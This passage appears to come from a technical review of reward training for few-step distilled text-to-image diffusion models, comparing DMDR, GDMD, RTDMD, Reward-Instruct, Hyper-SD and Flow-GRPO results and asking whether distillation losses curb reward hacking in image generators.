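DMDR can't use the reward from the beginning of training, because reward models score very poor pictures unreliably. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how poor a student's early pictures are in *GDMD*, a paper on a related method. They collected 10,000 pictures from the first 1,000 training steps, using prompts that mostly asked for a specific number of objects. Only 51% of the pictures passed an object-detection check, and 31% passed a counting check.

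The first stage of DMDR therefore relies on distillation, with the temporary adapter and the early emphasis on heavy noise described above. These two aids helped modestly. After 2,000 updates on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium), Jiang and colleagues measured an HPS of 29.1 with them and 28.5 without. (Papers in this area often multiply HPS by 100, so 29.1 means 0.291.)

A later version of the paper also weights the matching loss by reward in this stage, but as explained above, this doesn't produce the reward-tilted target that the paper states. For a one-dimensional teacher N(0, 1), a student N(m, 1) and a reward a·x, every sample moves by −m times a positive factor if training changes only m. The student's mean therefore moves toward 0 whatever the reward, whereas the KL from the tilted teacher is smallest at m = a/λ. This does little harm in a warm-up stage, but only the second stage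 trains the student toward the reward-tilted distribution.

In the second stage, the matching loss continues and the reward loss joins it:

L = L_matching + (reward weight) · L_reward

The reward loss can come from ReFL, GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Three reward methods, each with and without distillation

The second version of the paper has the most complete comparison. Jiang and colleagues trained an SD3-Medium student for 2,000 warm-up updates, then continued training from that point in seven ways. Their rewards were HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt. The reward-only runs kept each method's usual regulariser, so the experiment compares the matching loss with standard safeguards.

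| Continued training | HPS (trained on) | CLIP score (close to a training reward) | PickScore (held out) | Aesthetic predictor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.12 | 33.64 | 21.05 | 5.61 |
| Distillation only | 29.14 | 33.67 | 21.64 | 5.62 |
| ReFL only | 31.27 | 33.19 | 22.30 | 5.88 |
| ReFL + distillation | 32.90 | 34.62 | 22.76 | 6.18 |
| DPO only | 29.58 | 33.96 | 21.76 | 5.79 |
| DPO + distillation | 30.60 | 33.96 | 21.99 | 5.97 |
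| GRPO only | 29.44 | 33.91 | 21.80 | 5.79 |
| GRPO + distillation | 30.62 | 34.01 | 22.01 | 5.83 |

Adding distillation improved every measure for every reward method, except that CLIP score with DPO was nearly unchanged. The differences are probably too large to be sampling noise. When Dong and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with each of ten random seeds from their own DMDR student, PickScore had a standard deviation of 0.06. The PickScore gains from distillation in the table are between 0.22 and 0.46. However, nobody repeated the training, and results could vary more between training runs than between sampling seeds.

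The joint runs also scored higher on HPS, the reward that both kinds of run were trying to raise. Adding a penalty can only lower the highest average reward a student can reach, so the distillation loss must have done more than restrain the student. It may have kept improving the pictures of a student that had received only 2,000 warm-up updates, which would give the reward model better pictures to score. Or the regularisers in the reward-only runs may have held them back by tying them to that unfinished student. With ReFL, distillation alone added 0.02 to HPS and the reward alone added 2.16, but the two together added 3.78, more than the sum of the separate gains.

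The reward-only runs don't look hacked in the table, since their PickScore and aesthetic ratings rose above the starting point in all three cases. ReFL alone did lower the CLIP score, from 33.64 to 33.19, but this measure is close to one of the training rewards. Jiang and colleagues did see a sign of hacking in the pictures, which had a raster-like pattern after ReFL training without distillation. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor may not have detected it, just as held-out reward models failed to detect hacking that showed up in the human ratings collected by Shen and colleagues. The table is therefore good evidence that joint training produced better students by these measures, but weak evidence about reward hacking.

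ReFL gained more from distillation than GRPO and DPO did. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a few-step student predicts a clean picture at every step, so the reward's gradient reaches even the first step directly. They also suspect that distillation hinders GRPO and DPO, because both methods compare several pictures made from the same prompt, and a distilled student's pictures are more alike.

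### Reward variance as a sign of hacking

Jiang and colleagues offer a second argument that distillation reduces hacking. In their training plots, the reward varied much more with the matching loss than with the traditional regulariser. Following the earlier paper *RewardDance*, they treat this variation as a sign of robustness, since a generator that has collapsed onto one high-reward trick should earn nearly the same reward every time.

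That reasoning covers only one kind of hacking. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, the teacher's rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.006, because nine in ten of its pictures are sound and earn the same reward, 0.28. After training at λ = 0.01, the standard deviation grows fivefold, to 0.034, even though the student's pictures are far worse and almost two thirds of them have grid artifacts.

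Low variation can also have a harmless cause, since a student that learns to draw every prompt competently will earn more even rewards than one that succeeds only sometimes. A curve averaged over prompts mixes easy and hard prompts, so it can keep fluctuating even if the student makes the same picture every time it gets the same prompt. Measuring variation among pictures of one prompt would help detect that collapse, but a held-out measure of quality is still necessary.

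### Prompt-following and the reward weight

The fourth version of the paper has stronger evidence, and it is the paper's clearest case of a reward rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. When Jiang and colleagues trained SD3-Medium on the reward alone, the training reward went up but the score on DPG-Bench collapsed. DPG-Bench tests how well images follow long prompts and was not part of the reward. Glossier surfaces or stronger colours would do little to raise its score, so it is less likely than PickScore to share the reward's flaws.

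Keeping the matching loss in place did not guarantee good prompt-following, however. It depended on how strongly the reward counted:

| SD3-Medium student | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|
| Before joint training | 82.44 |
| Joint training, reward weight 0.5 | 85.30 |
| Joint training, reward weight 2.0 | 82.48 |

Joint training gained 2.86 points at a reward weight of 0.5 but only 0.04 at a weight of 2. Nearly all the benefit disappeared at the higher weight, but the student was still no worse than before, so it had not hacked the reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, at least on this measure.

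This bears on the paper's claim, already doubtful in theory, that the matching loss projects the reward's effect onto the teacher's support (the set of pictures the teacher can produce). A projection would keep the student within that set at any reward weight, but with a weighted sum of the two losses, the student moves further from the teacher as the reward weight grows. In the one-dimensional case, quadrupling the weight quadruples the distance.

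The sweep fits the weighted sum better than a projection, but doesn't strictly rule out a projection. The teacher itself ignores parts of some prompts, so a student could lose points on DPG-Bench while producing only pictures that the teacher might have made. In that case, even a perfect projection would not protect prompt-following. Either way, the developer has to find a suitable reward weight and needs a held-out benchmark to recognise it.

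An average score can also rise while scores for particular skills fall. In the second version of the paper, the four-step SD3-Medium student scored 84.96 on DPG-Bench, against 84.08 for its 50-evaluation teacher, and its overall GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.64. Within GenEval, two-object prompts improved from 0.74 to 0.84 and colours from 0.67 to 0.81, but counting fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and position from 0.34 to 0.25. The larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 student also scored lower on counting and position.

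Jiang and colleagues attribute these lower scores to weaknesses in the reward models. Distillation may also be partly responsible, because Dong and colleagues tested an ordinary DMD student with no reward training and it scored only 0.56 on counting and 0.17 on position. Dong and colleagues also reported lower scores for the teacher than Jiang and colleagues did, with 0.57 on counting and 0.21 on position, so some of the apparent fall in counting may come from differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark.

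### GDMD and a second test of the reward weight

GDMD changes what the reward model looks at. Each matching update implies a target, which is the student's picture after it has moved along the difference between the teacher's score and its own. Dong and colleagues give the reward model both the current picture and this target, and convert the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1:

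r = 1/2 + 1/2 · clamp( (R̃(target) − R̃(picture)) / Z, −1, 1 )

Here Z is a scaling constant, and the clamp limits the fraction to the range from −1 to 1. If the target has a higher reward than the picture, r is above one half, and a loss borrowed from DiffusionNFT moves the student towards the target. If the target's reward is lower, the loss moves the student away from it. The ordinary matching loss still applies with a weight of 1, and the reward loss normally has a weight of 0.1.

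In principle this restrains training more tightly than adding a separate reward gradient, because the reward can only accept or reject updates that come from distillation. If the student's and teacher's scores agreed everywhere, the target would equal the picture and there would be no change to accept or reject. In practice the teacher's score includes classifier-free guidance, so the matching updates keep producing targets with exaggerated features. A reward model that favours strong colour will tend to accept them.

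Dong and colleagues varied the weight of the reward loss on SD3-Medium while keeping the matching loss fixed. They trained on HPS and a CLIP score, so the last three columns are held-out measures.

| Weight of reward loss | HPS (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DMD only) | 28.91 | 21.62 | 0.97 | 5.56 |
| 0.01 | 28.11 | 21.72 | 1.03 | 5.60 |
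| 0.05 | 29.82 | 22.46 | 1.27 | 5.81 |
| 0.1 | 30.76 | 22.46 | 1.27 | 5.87 |
| 0.5 | 30.82 | 22.24 | 1.22 | 5.87 |
| 1.0 | 29.98 | 22.02 | 1.11 | 5.96 |
| 2.0 | 30.37 | 21.85 | 1.15 | 6.03 |

PickScore was highest at weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and by 2.0 it had lost almost three quarters of its gain. The aesthetic rating kept rising up to 2.0. But at weights of 1 and 2 the images could be visibly over-saturated, and Dong and colleagues warn that a held-out automatic reward does not independently guarantee quality. All three held-out measures were still higher than with DMD alone, so a developer who checked only for improvement would have accepted the over-saturated student.

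GDMD's sweep of the reward weight agrees with DMDR's, although the reward loss, the held-out measures and the research group all differ. In both sweeps, the matching loss was present throughout, a moderate reward weight worked well and a high one lost most of the gain. GDMD's reward loss also contains the matching direction, so its weights aren't directly comparable with DMDR's.

Dong and colleagues also compared GDMD against distillation combined separately with ReFL, GRPO and DiffusionNFT. GDMD had the best result on HPS and all three held-out measures. In a study with 137 participants and 20 prompts, it also won 62.7% of the comparisons with DMDR for picture quality. All of these students kept the matching loss, and the paper has no reward-only run. In the paper's DMDR run without the warm-up stage, artifacts appeared in the backgrounds and PickScore barely improved. The matching loss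 was active in that run too, so it did not prevent artifacts when reward training began too early.

### Conflicting results for DMDR

Later papers list much weaker results for DMDR than the original paper does. The table compares the figures for SD3-Medium.

| Model and source of the figures | HPS | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original paper | 28.40 | 22.18 | 5.59 |
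| DMDR, original paper | 31.90 | 22.36 | 5.85 |
| Teacher, later papers | 28.10 | 22.32 | 5.57 |
| DMDR, later papers | 29.31 | 21.65 | 5.51 |

The student beats its teacher on both held-out measures in the original figures but falls below it on both in the later ones. The lower figures appear in the main results of Huang and colleagues, who introduced reward-tilted distribution matching distillation (RTDMD). They say they took some results for rival methods from the GDMD paper, and their DMDR row is identical to the one in that paper, where Dong and colleagues mark it as their own reproduction. The two later papers therefore contain only one measurement of DMDR.

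The gap probably arose because the reproduced student was worse than the original. Both sets of figures are nearly the same for the teacher, so a difference in measurement doesn't explain it. Sampling noise doesn't either, since the PickScore gap of 0.7 is more than ten times the standard deviation between random seeds. The reproduced student's figures are the same as those Dong and colleagues give for distillation plus ReFL. In their experiments, ReFL was the weakest of the reward methods on every held-out measure, whereas in the original experiments it was the strongest.

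In a second reproduction, Fan and colleagues rebuilt the GRPO version of DMDR and got a result in between. On 10,000 prompts from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, their student scored 29.50 on HPS and 22.77 on PickScore, slightly above the teacher's 29.00 and 22.72.

The benefit of joint training thus seems to depend heavily on implementation. Later papers may also overstate how much newer methods improve on DMDR, because they compare those methods with weaker copies of it.

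### RTDMD

Huang and colleagues report the largest gains. They distilled SD3-Medium into a four-step student over 1,500 updates, then trained the student for 1,000 more on HPS, a CLIP score and the matching loss together. The student scored higher than its teacher on three held-out measures, with 22.86 against 22.32 on PickScore, 5.96 against 5.57 on the aesthetic rating, and 1.30 against 1.08 on ImageReward.

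The newer generator FLUX.2 4B was also trained on PickScore and GenEval, starting from its released four-step version. Its GenEval score rose from 77% to 90%. Two measures that were not used as rewards also improved. GenEval2, a newer benchmark of the same kind, rose from 24% to 28%, and accuracy in rendering text rose from 64% to 69%. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to skills that the rewards didn't directly measure, but the gain in percentage points was much larger on GenEval.

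These results don't isolate the effect of the matching loss. The ablations, which are runs that remove or replace one part of a method, all keep distribution matching. They compare ways of estimating the reward's gradient and ways of keeping the tracking network accurate. The three measures in these ablations, HPS, PickScore and a CLIP score, were also the training rewards. Even so, the CLIP score fell from 28.2 to 27.6 with ordinary GRPO, while the other two rose. RTDMD's own estimator raised all three.

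The strength of the penalty in these runs is also hard to judge. Huang and colleagues set the reward weight to 1 throughout, which corresponds to λ = 1 in their formula for the reward-tilted teacher. For HPS on its original scale from 0 to 1, that would be a very strict penalty, because a picture with a reward 0.06 above another's would become only 6% more common relative to it.

But for all steps except the last, RTDMD uses group-relative advantages, which divide each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If that standard deviation is 0.02, a reward gap of 0.06 between two pictures becomes 3, and the factor e³ makes the better-rewarded picture about 20 times as common. Dividing by 0.02 has the same effect as cutting λ from 1 to 0.02, and the size of the cut differs from prompt to prompt. The formula with λ = 1 therefore doesn't describe this training's target distribution.

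### TDM-R1 and Flash-DMD

TDM-R1, another method from 2026, extends a relative of DMD to rewards that have no gradient. Huang and colleagues quote its GenEval results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium next to their own:

| Version of the generator | Steps | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | many | 0.63 |
| Distillation alone (TDM) | 4 | 0.61 |
| TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.92 |
| RTDMD | 4 | 0.94 |
| Flow-GRPO | 40 | 0.95 |

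The comparison strongly supports adding a reward to distillation, because distillation alone left the result almost unchanged. However, it can't show whether distillation limited reward hacking, because it didn't include a four-step student trained on the reward without distillation, and GenEval was both the reward and the test.

Flash-DMD, accepted at CVPR 2026, also continues distillation during reward training. Unlike DMDR, it uses an adversarial loss on the finished pixels, which Fan and colleagues say makes distillation faster and more stable. *Decoupled DMD* found that an adversarial loss can remove artifacts by itself, so Flash-DMD's results are less direct evidence of what distribution matching contributes.

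### Measuring the distance from the teacher

Unlike the other groups, Fan and colleagues measured how far each trained model's pictures lie from the original teacher's. They computed FID twice, against real photographs and against the teacher's output. Their method, GNDMR, treats the matching term as another reward and normalises it within each group of pictures. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DMD2 is the only student in the table with no reward training.

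| Model | Steps | HPS | FID from real photographs | FID from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 27.78 | 20.69 | – |
| Teacher trained with Flow-GRPO | 50 | 31.81 | 29.27 | 9.39 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 30.44 | 26.64 | 14.63 |
| DMDR, reproduced | 4 | 30.83 | 26.05 | 16.73 |
| GNDMR | 4 | 31.25 | 24.44 | 13.93 |

The model trained with Flow-GRPO is the only one here that learned from a reward without a distillation loss. It earned the highest HPS and stayed closer to the teacher than any of the students, but it moved furthest from real photographs. The number of sampling steps confounds this comparison, because the Flow-GRPO model kept all 50. Cutting the steps to four put the DMD2 student 14.63 from the teacher before any reward was used. On the older SD3-Medium, the reward-trained teacher and GNDMR were almost equally far from the original, at 12.39 and 12.21.

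Without any reward, DMD2 scored 2.66 points higher on HPS than the teacher, which is about three quarters of GNDMR's total gain. Guidance in the distillation loss may be responsible, since it pushes pictures towards strong colour much as a reward would. On SD3-Medium, however, DMD2 scored below the teacher. A rise in HPS over the teacher's value is therefore a poor measure of how much a student has learned from the reward.

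Fan and colleagues also compared their student with and without an added reward. On SD3-Medium, distribution matching alone gave an FID of 23.07 against real photographs. Adding HPS as a reward to the same matching term worsened the FID to 24.47, while adding PickScore instead improved it slightly, to 22.32.

They trained all of their few-step students with the matching term, but they did test what happens when the balance between matching and reward drifts. In their formulation, a factor that changes during training multiplies the matching term, so a fixed reward weight doesn't keep the two terms in proportion. With fixed weights, training GNDMR or their version of DMDR was often unstable or gained little reward. When they multiplied the reward by the same changing factor, HPS rose steadily and training did not collapse.

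## Training runs in which distillation did not prevent collapse

Diff-Instruct++ added a reward to a distribution matching loss a year before DMDR did, and in one set of tests its student collapsed despite the matching loss. Luo, Hu and colleagues published those tests in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* (March 2025), eight months before DMDR appeared. They concluded that distillation had become a compute-heavy regulariser, and proposed a way to train few-step students without it. They first called their method R0, then renamed both the method and the paper *Reward-Instruct*. The first author is Yihong Luo, but Weijian Luo, who introduced Diff-Instruct++, is a co-author, which makes a careless reproduction of that method less likely.

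### Two methods that collapsed on HPSv2.1

Luo and colleagues first noticed faults in pictures from earlier papers. Some samples from Diff-Instruct++ and RG-LCM had stray lettering or repeated objects in the background. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced RG-LCM, which also adds a reward to a distillation loss. But RG-LCM uses a consistency loss, which trains the student to predict the same finished picture from neighbouring points on the teacher's sampling path.

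The original versions of these methods used HPSv2.0 or ImageReward. When Luo and colleagues rebuilt them with HPSv2.1 as the reward, both students collapsed. They show the collapse in sample pictures and don't count failures, but their main comparison gives some idea of how severe it was. The comparison also includes the model from *Hyper-SD* (Ren, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which was distilled first and then trained on rewards. All the models are based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and FID compares their pictures with photographs from COCO.

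| Model | Steps | HPSv2.1 (×100) | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 30.19 | 5.87 | 34.28 | 0.81 | 29.11 |
| Hyper-SD | 4 | 30.24 | 5.78 | 31.49 | 0.90 | 30.32 |
| RG-LCM | 4 | 31.44 | 6.12 | 29.14 | 0.67 | 52.01 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 4 | 31.83 | 6.09 | 29.22 | 0.72 | 55.52 |
| Reward-Instruct | 4 | 33.70 | 6.11 | 32.13 | 1.22 | 33.79 |
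| Reward-Instruct, rewards at every step | 4 | 34.37 | 6.20 | 32.97 | 1.27 | 37.53 |

Diff-Instruct++ scored 1.64 points higher on HPS than the original model, but its CLIP score fell by 5 points and its FID almost doubled. Its ImageReward also fell, which suggests that HPSv2.1 was the training reward in this run too. The table has no four-step student distilled without a reward, so some of the loss may come from cutting 25 steps to 4. But Hyper-SD made the same cut with almost no change in FID, so fewer steps alone needn't cause such a large loss.

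The collapse of RG-LCM is weak evidence about distribution matching because its consistency loss doesn't compare the distribution of the student's pictures with the teacher's. The collapse of Diff-Instruct++ is a more serious challenge to the idea that distribution matching prevents collapse, because Diff-Instruct++ uses the same kind of reverse KL loss and tracking network as DMDR.

### The reward gradient and the distillation gradient

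To find out why the matching loss had failed, Luo and colleagues trained Diff-Instruct++ with its best published settings and recorded the gradients of the reward and that loss. The reward gradient was far larger throughout, and the cosine similarity between the two gradients fell as training went on. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

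Suppose, for illustration, that the reward gradient is ten times as long as the distillation gradient. If the two are at right angles, distillation turns the combined update by only about 6 degrees. If they point in opposite directions, distillation cancels a tenth of the reward gradient. In either case the student is updated almost as it would be with the reward alone, but the tracking network still uses memory and computing time. Luo and colleagues therefore call distillation a "costly regularization".

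Luo and colleagues take the falling similarity as a sign that the matching loss was starting to restrain reward hacking. Early in training, the teacher and the reward both push a poor student towards cleaner pictures. Once the reward starts to pull the student away from the teacher, a working penalty has to pull it back. Dong and colleagues see such conflict as a flaw in DMDR and argue that it can lead training into reward hacking, but a penalty can't restrain the reward without opposing it. The falling similarity therefore doesn't count against the matching loss.

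The imbalance in size is more worrying. In the earlier one-dimensional case, the reward's push is constant, while the penalty's pull grows in proportion to the student's distance from the teacher until the two balance. If the pull is a tenth of the push, the student is only a tenth of the way to the point where they balance. A student that collapses while the reward gradient still dominates has therefore collapsed well before reaching that point.

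This is evidence that the penalty was too weak at those settings, but a larger λ might have been enough. The original Diff-Instruct++ experiments used reward weights as high as 1,000, so the reward dominated partly because of the weights chosen. Those settings had produced good results on automatic metrics with ImageReward as the reward. Weijian Luo reports that a one-step student based on the generator PixArt-α reached an HPSv2.0 score of 28.48, higher than SDXL or DMD2.

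### How Reward-Instruct trains a student

Reward-Instruct starts with a student that has the teacher's weights but takes only four steps. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The student makes a picture, with a random sampling setting at each step.
2. Each reward model supplies a gradient for the picture, which the training program scales to a standard length.
3. The program adds noise to the picture, and the frozen teacher supplies a direction for classifier-free guidance.
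4. A penalty pulls the student's weights back towards the teacher's.
5. The student's weights change according to the sum of these terms.

#### Random sampling settings

The setting in step 1, η, controls the noise that goes back into the picture between steps:

new noise = η · (noise the student predicts) + √(1 − η²) · (fresh random noise)

η sets how much of the sampler's noise is fresh, from all of it at η = 0 to none at η = 1. At η = 0.6, the sampler multiplies the existing noise by 0.6 and the fresh noise by 0.8. The squares of these factors add up to 1, so the total variance stays the same. Different values of η give noticeably different styles and layouts from the same starting noise, so drawing η at random between 0 and 1 means the student is scored on a wider range of pictures. A trick that works at only one value of η would therefore raise the student's reward less.

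#### A limit on the weights

The penalty in step 4 is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's weights, ‖W_student − W_teacher‖². Luo and colleagues compare it to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They also suggest training only a small adapter, which further limits the possible changes. The *Reward-Instruct* version of the paper describes training as sampling from a reward-tilted distribution over weights, whereas the methods discussed earlier tilt a distribution over images.

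The distance between weights is easy to compute but only roughly indicates how much the pictures change. Suppose the student's samples are m + σz, where z is standard random noise, m is a weight that training can change and σ is fixed. The teacher has m = 0. Moving m to 0.02 gives a weight penalty of 0.0004 whatever the value of σ. The KL is 0.0002 if σ = 1 but 2 if σ = 0.01, because the shift is then twice the teacher's standard deviation. The teacher's weights also make poor pictures in four steps, so a very strong weight penalty would prevent the student from learning to make good pictures in four steps.

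#### Several rewards at once

Training on HPSv2.1 alone gave over-saturated pictures, even with random sampling and the weight penalty. Luo and colleagues therefore combined several rewards, including HPSv2.1, ImageReward and a CLIP score. They assume that each reward model's errors are random and not shared with the others, so a picture that scores well on all of them is likely to be good.

That assumption is doubtful, because several common reward models come from CLIP and favour smooth pictures with little detail. Still, in a test with a weak weight penalty and no random sampling, three rewards that each performed badly alone produced pictures of reasonable quality when combined. Combining rewards may help even if only some of their errors differ.

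Simply adding the rewards left the CLIP score low, so the program divides each reward's gradient by its length. Gradients of length 5 and 0.5, for example, both become length 1 and count equally. A possible drawback is that a reward with almost nothing left to gain affects the update as much as one with a lot to gain. GRPO has a similar weakness when it divides tiny reward differences by their standard deviation.

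#### What the teacher still contributes

Reward-Instruct keeps the teacher but removes the tracking network and the matching loss. In the terms of *Decoupled DMD*, it keeps the guidance term and replaces the matching term with other regularisers. Luo and colleagues found that guidance gave reasonable pictures only after they added random sampling and the weight penalty. *Decoupled DMD* likewise found that guidance alone leads to collapse.

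Most reward models take small inputs, for example 224 pixels square, so their scores barely reflect fine detail in a picture 1,024 pixels square. Luo and colleagues also use the teacher to sharpen large pictures. They fine-tune a copy of it on low-resolution images and move the student's pictures in the direction of the teacher's score minus the copy's score. This has the same form as the matching update, with the low-resolution copy in place of the tracking network.

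### Does Reward-Instruct refute the case for distillation?

HPSv2.1, the CLIP score and ImageReward were among Reward-Instruct's training rewards, so its high scores on them are not independent evidence. Its aesthetic rating of 6.11 is about the same as those of Diff-Instruct++ and RG-LCM. The clearest difference on a held-out metric is in FID, which was 33.79 for Reward-Instruct and 55.52 for Diff-Instruct++. A variant that applies the rewards at every sampling step learned faster and scored higher on HPS, but its FID rose to 37.53, so here too a higher reward came with images further from real photographs.

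The comparison also changes two things at once, because Reward-Instruct has different regularisers and more rewards. The runs with HPSv2.1 as the only reward are fairer. Luo and colleagues report fewer artifacts with Reward-Instruct than with either older method, but they base this on sample pictures.

The approach can also be applied to a newer generator, SD3-Medium. The four-step student scored 6.27 on the aesthetic predictor, against 5.84 for the 28-step original, but its FID was worse, at 31.97 against 28.72. Its CLIP score fell slightly, from 34.13 to 33.89, even though a CLIP score was one of its rewards. These measures might not detect a loss of prompt-following like the one Jiang and colleagues found with DPG-Bench when they trained SD3-Medium on rewards alone.

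The experiments are good evidence that a matching loss is neither necessary for stability nor enough to guarantee it. They don't rule out that the loss acts as a regulariser, because Luo and colleagues did not train Diff-Instruct++ on HPSv2.1 with and without it, keeping everything else the same. If the version without the loss had collapsed sooner or more severely, that would have shown that the loss helped, though not enough to prevent collapse. Their own tests also undercut the title "Rewards Are Enough", because without the weight penalty the student could collapse even when trained on several rewards.

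### Why DMDR did not collapse on the same reward

Jiang and colleagues also trained by backpropagating through the HPSv2.1 reward model, but their joint run kept improving on DPG-Bench. Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results.

An added CLIP reward can't be the whole explanation, because the test with and without the matching loss in the latest version of the DMDR paper used HPSv2.1 as its only reward. Many DMDR runs did add a CLIP reward, and it may well have helped them, since images from Diff-Instruct++ came to match their prompts much less closely.

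The number of steps is also unlikely to have caused the collapse. The collapsed students in the comparison by Luo and colleagues took four steps, and many DMDR students also take four. DMDR even worked with a one-step student of SDXL, which scored 22.85 on PickScore and 6.12 on the aesthetic predictor, compared with 22.11 and 5.65 for the 50-step original.

Reward weight is a more likely cause of the collapse. DMDR itself lost nearly all of its gain on DPG-Bench when the weight rose from 0.5 to 2. The weights in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the methods scale their losses differently. HPSv2.1 scores also have a much narrower range than ImageReward scores, so a developer who switches from ImageReward to HPSv2.1 has to raise the weight to get a similar effect on training, and can easily raise it too far.

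The student's starting point may matter as much. In the DMDR test, the student had 1,000 updates of distillation before the reward was added. When Dong and colleagues left out DMDR's warm-up, the student's backgrounds developed artifacts. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) describes a mechanism that could explain this. If the reward moves the student's pictures outside the range that the teacher learned from, the teacher's predictions become unreliable and the distillation loss no longer guides the student back. A small difference in the starting point or the reward weight could then determine whether the student recovers or collapses.

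The generator may also have contributed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is smaller and older than the generators in DMDR's main tests, and Ren and colleagues observed that other few-step methods often severely degraded its pictures. A student that already makes poor pictures in four steps may be more prone to reward hacking.

The two methods could behave the same way and still give results that seem to conflict if the training runs differed in length. A student moves gradually towards its balance point, so a short run may stop before the pictures deteriorate. The two groups also judged failure differently, as Luo and colleagues looked at sample pictures, while Jiang and colleagues plotted the reward on test prompts and the DPG-Bench score. Over-saturated pictures can still follow their prompts, so a student might pass one test and fail the other.

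Different tests probably don't explain the whole difference in results, though. When Fan and colleagues reproduced DMDR on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its FID from photographs was slightly better than that of a student trained by DMD2 without a reward, whereas FID nearly doubled with Diff-Instruct++.

To settle the conflict, researchers could distil one student from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one from SD3-Medium, then train copies of each on HPSv2.1 alone. Some copies would use Diff-Instruct++, some DMDR and some no matching loss, with several reward weights and random seeds. The fairest comparison would be between copies with the same HPS, because equal weights don't mean equal pressure from the reward. If the copies with a matching loss had better human ratings and DPG-Bench scores at the same HPS, the loss would be a useful regulariser even if every copy eventually collapsed. Repeating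 the runs without the initial distillation would show how much the starting point matters.

### Hyper-SD and reward training after distillation

Hyper-SD, from April 2024, uses the older approach that DMDR was meant to replace. Ren and colleagues at ByteDance distilled SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a consistency loss, applied first to short segments of the sampling path and then to longer ones. After that, they trained the distilled models on rewards. Only the one-step version also went through a stage of distribution matching.

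Two features of the reward stage may have limited over-optimisation. First, the loss for the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward was max(0, α − reward), where α is a target score. With a target of 6, a picture that scores 5.7 adds 0.3 to the loss, while one that scores 6.1 adds nothing, so the loss does not push its score higher. Second, Ren and colleagues added noise to real photographs with labelled objects, had the student restore them and checked whether a segmentation network still found the objects in the right shapes. This gave the student feedback on structural faults that ordinary preference rewards often miss.

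Reward training raised the four-step SDXL student's scores on both of its aesthetic rewards, from 5.66 to 5.74 on the aesthetic predictor and from 0.78 to 0.93 on ImageReward. PickScore, which was held out, rose from 22.9 to 23.2 and the CLIP score barely changed, so by these measures the student did not hack its rewards.

Ren and colleagues say only that reward training "may unintentionally alter the output domain". They report no measurements of how far or how fast this happens, and don't describe the quick drift that Jiang and colleagues attribute to Hyper-SD. As a precaution, they stored the effects of reward training in a separate adapter. A user can merge it with the distillation adapter at a chosen strength, giving up some of the reward gain to get pictures closer to the original model's.

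The later paper *Flash-DMD* reports a more serious problem, "oil painting" artifacts. It attributes them to earlier reward training on distilled models and names Hyper-SD as an example. Yet of the students in the table above, Hyper-SD has the FID closest to the original model's. Its HPS is also almost unchanged, so the small drift may reflect gentle reward training more than good protection. FID may also miss a painted texture that people would notice at once.

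### Distillation losses in later work

Yihong Luo later returned to a distribution matching loss in *TDM-R1* (2026), a method for rewards that have no gradient. In the paper's tests, adding a standard reinforcement learning loss to the distillation loss lowered image quality. According to the paper, standard reinforcement learning for diffusion models trains the student to denoise pictures in a way that conflicts with the reverse KL objective. TDM-R1 instead trains a second diffusion model to stand in for the reward and updates it along with the student. This worked better than a frozen stand-in, partly because the frozen one had learned from pictures unlike the student's. A matching loss can therefore fail because of how the reward reaches the student, as well as because of its weight.

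Wu, Weijian Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* that one-step methods which apply the reward to finished pictures and the matching loss to noisy ones often raise the reward while lowering image fidelity. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a loss averaged over noise levels barely constrains fine texture, while a reward on the finished picture can change it freely.

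The proposed remedies differ on whether to keep the teacher during reward training. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* criticises training on distillation and reward together from the start, but reuses its distillation loss as a regulariser once the student can make good pictures. *DualHeads* (2026) starts with a distilled student and does its reward training without a teacher, using only rewards and a set of reference samples. Its four-step student came close to the task rewards of 40-step reinforcement learning methods while preserving image quality.

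## Per-step penalties, clipping and selective penalties

Reward training for image generators almost always includes some safeguard against reward hacking, so a distillation loss has to beat those safeguards, not just unrestrained training. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty on the denoising steps. DPOK used one with early diffusion models in 2023, and Liu and colleagues applied the idea to flow-matching generators with Flow-GRPO in May 2025. The penalty works but slows training, and several groups have since looked for ways to get the same protection while slowing training less.

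### The per-step penalty in Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO's random sampler draws each new, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve. The trained model and the reference model use the same variance and differ only in where the curve is centred. The KL divergence for one step is therefore the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance. In terms of the predicted velocities, this is

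KL = (Δt/2) · ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² · ‖v − v_ref‖²

where Δt is the length of the step and σ controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds. Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)), which reduces the formula to about

1.6 · Δt · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v − v_ref‖²

The same difference in velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.1, when the sampler is refining details, as at t = 0.9, when it is forming the composition. Distribution matching that weights all noise levels equally has the opposite bias and hardly restrains fine texture.

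Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. They set λ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore. They measured quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts.

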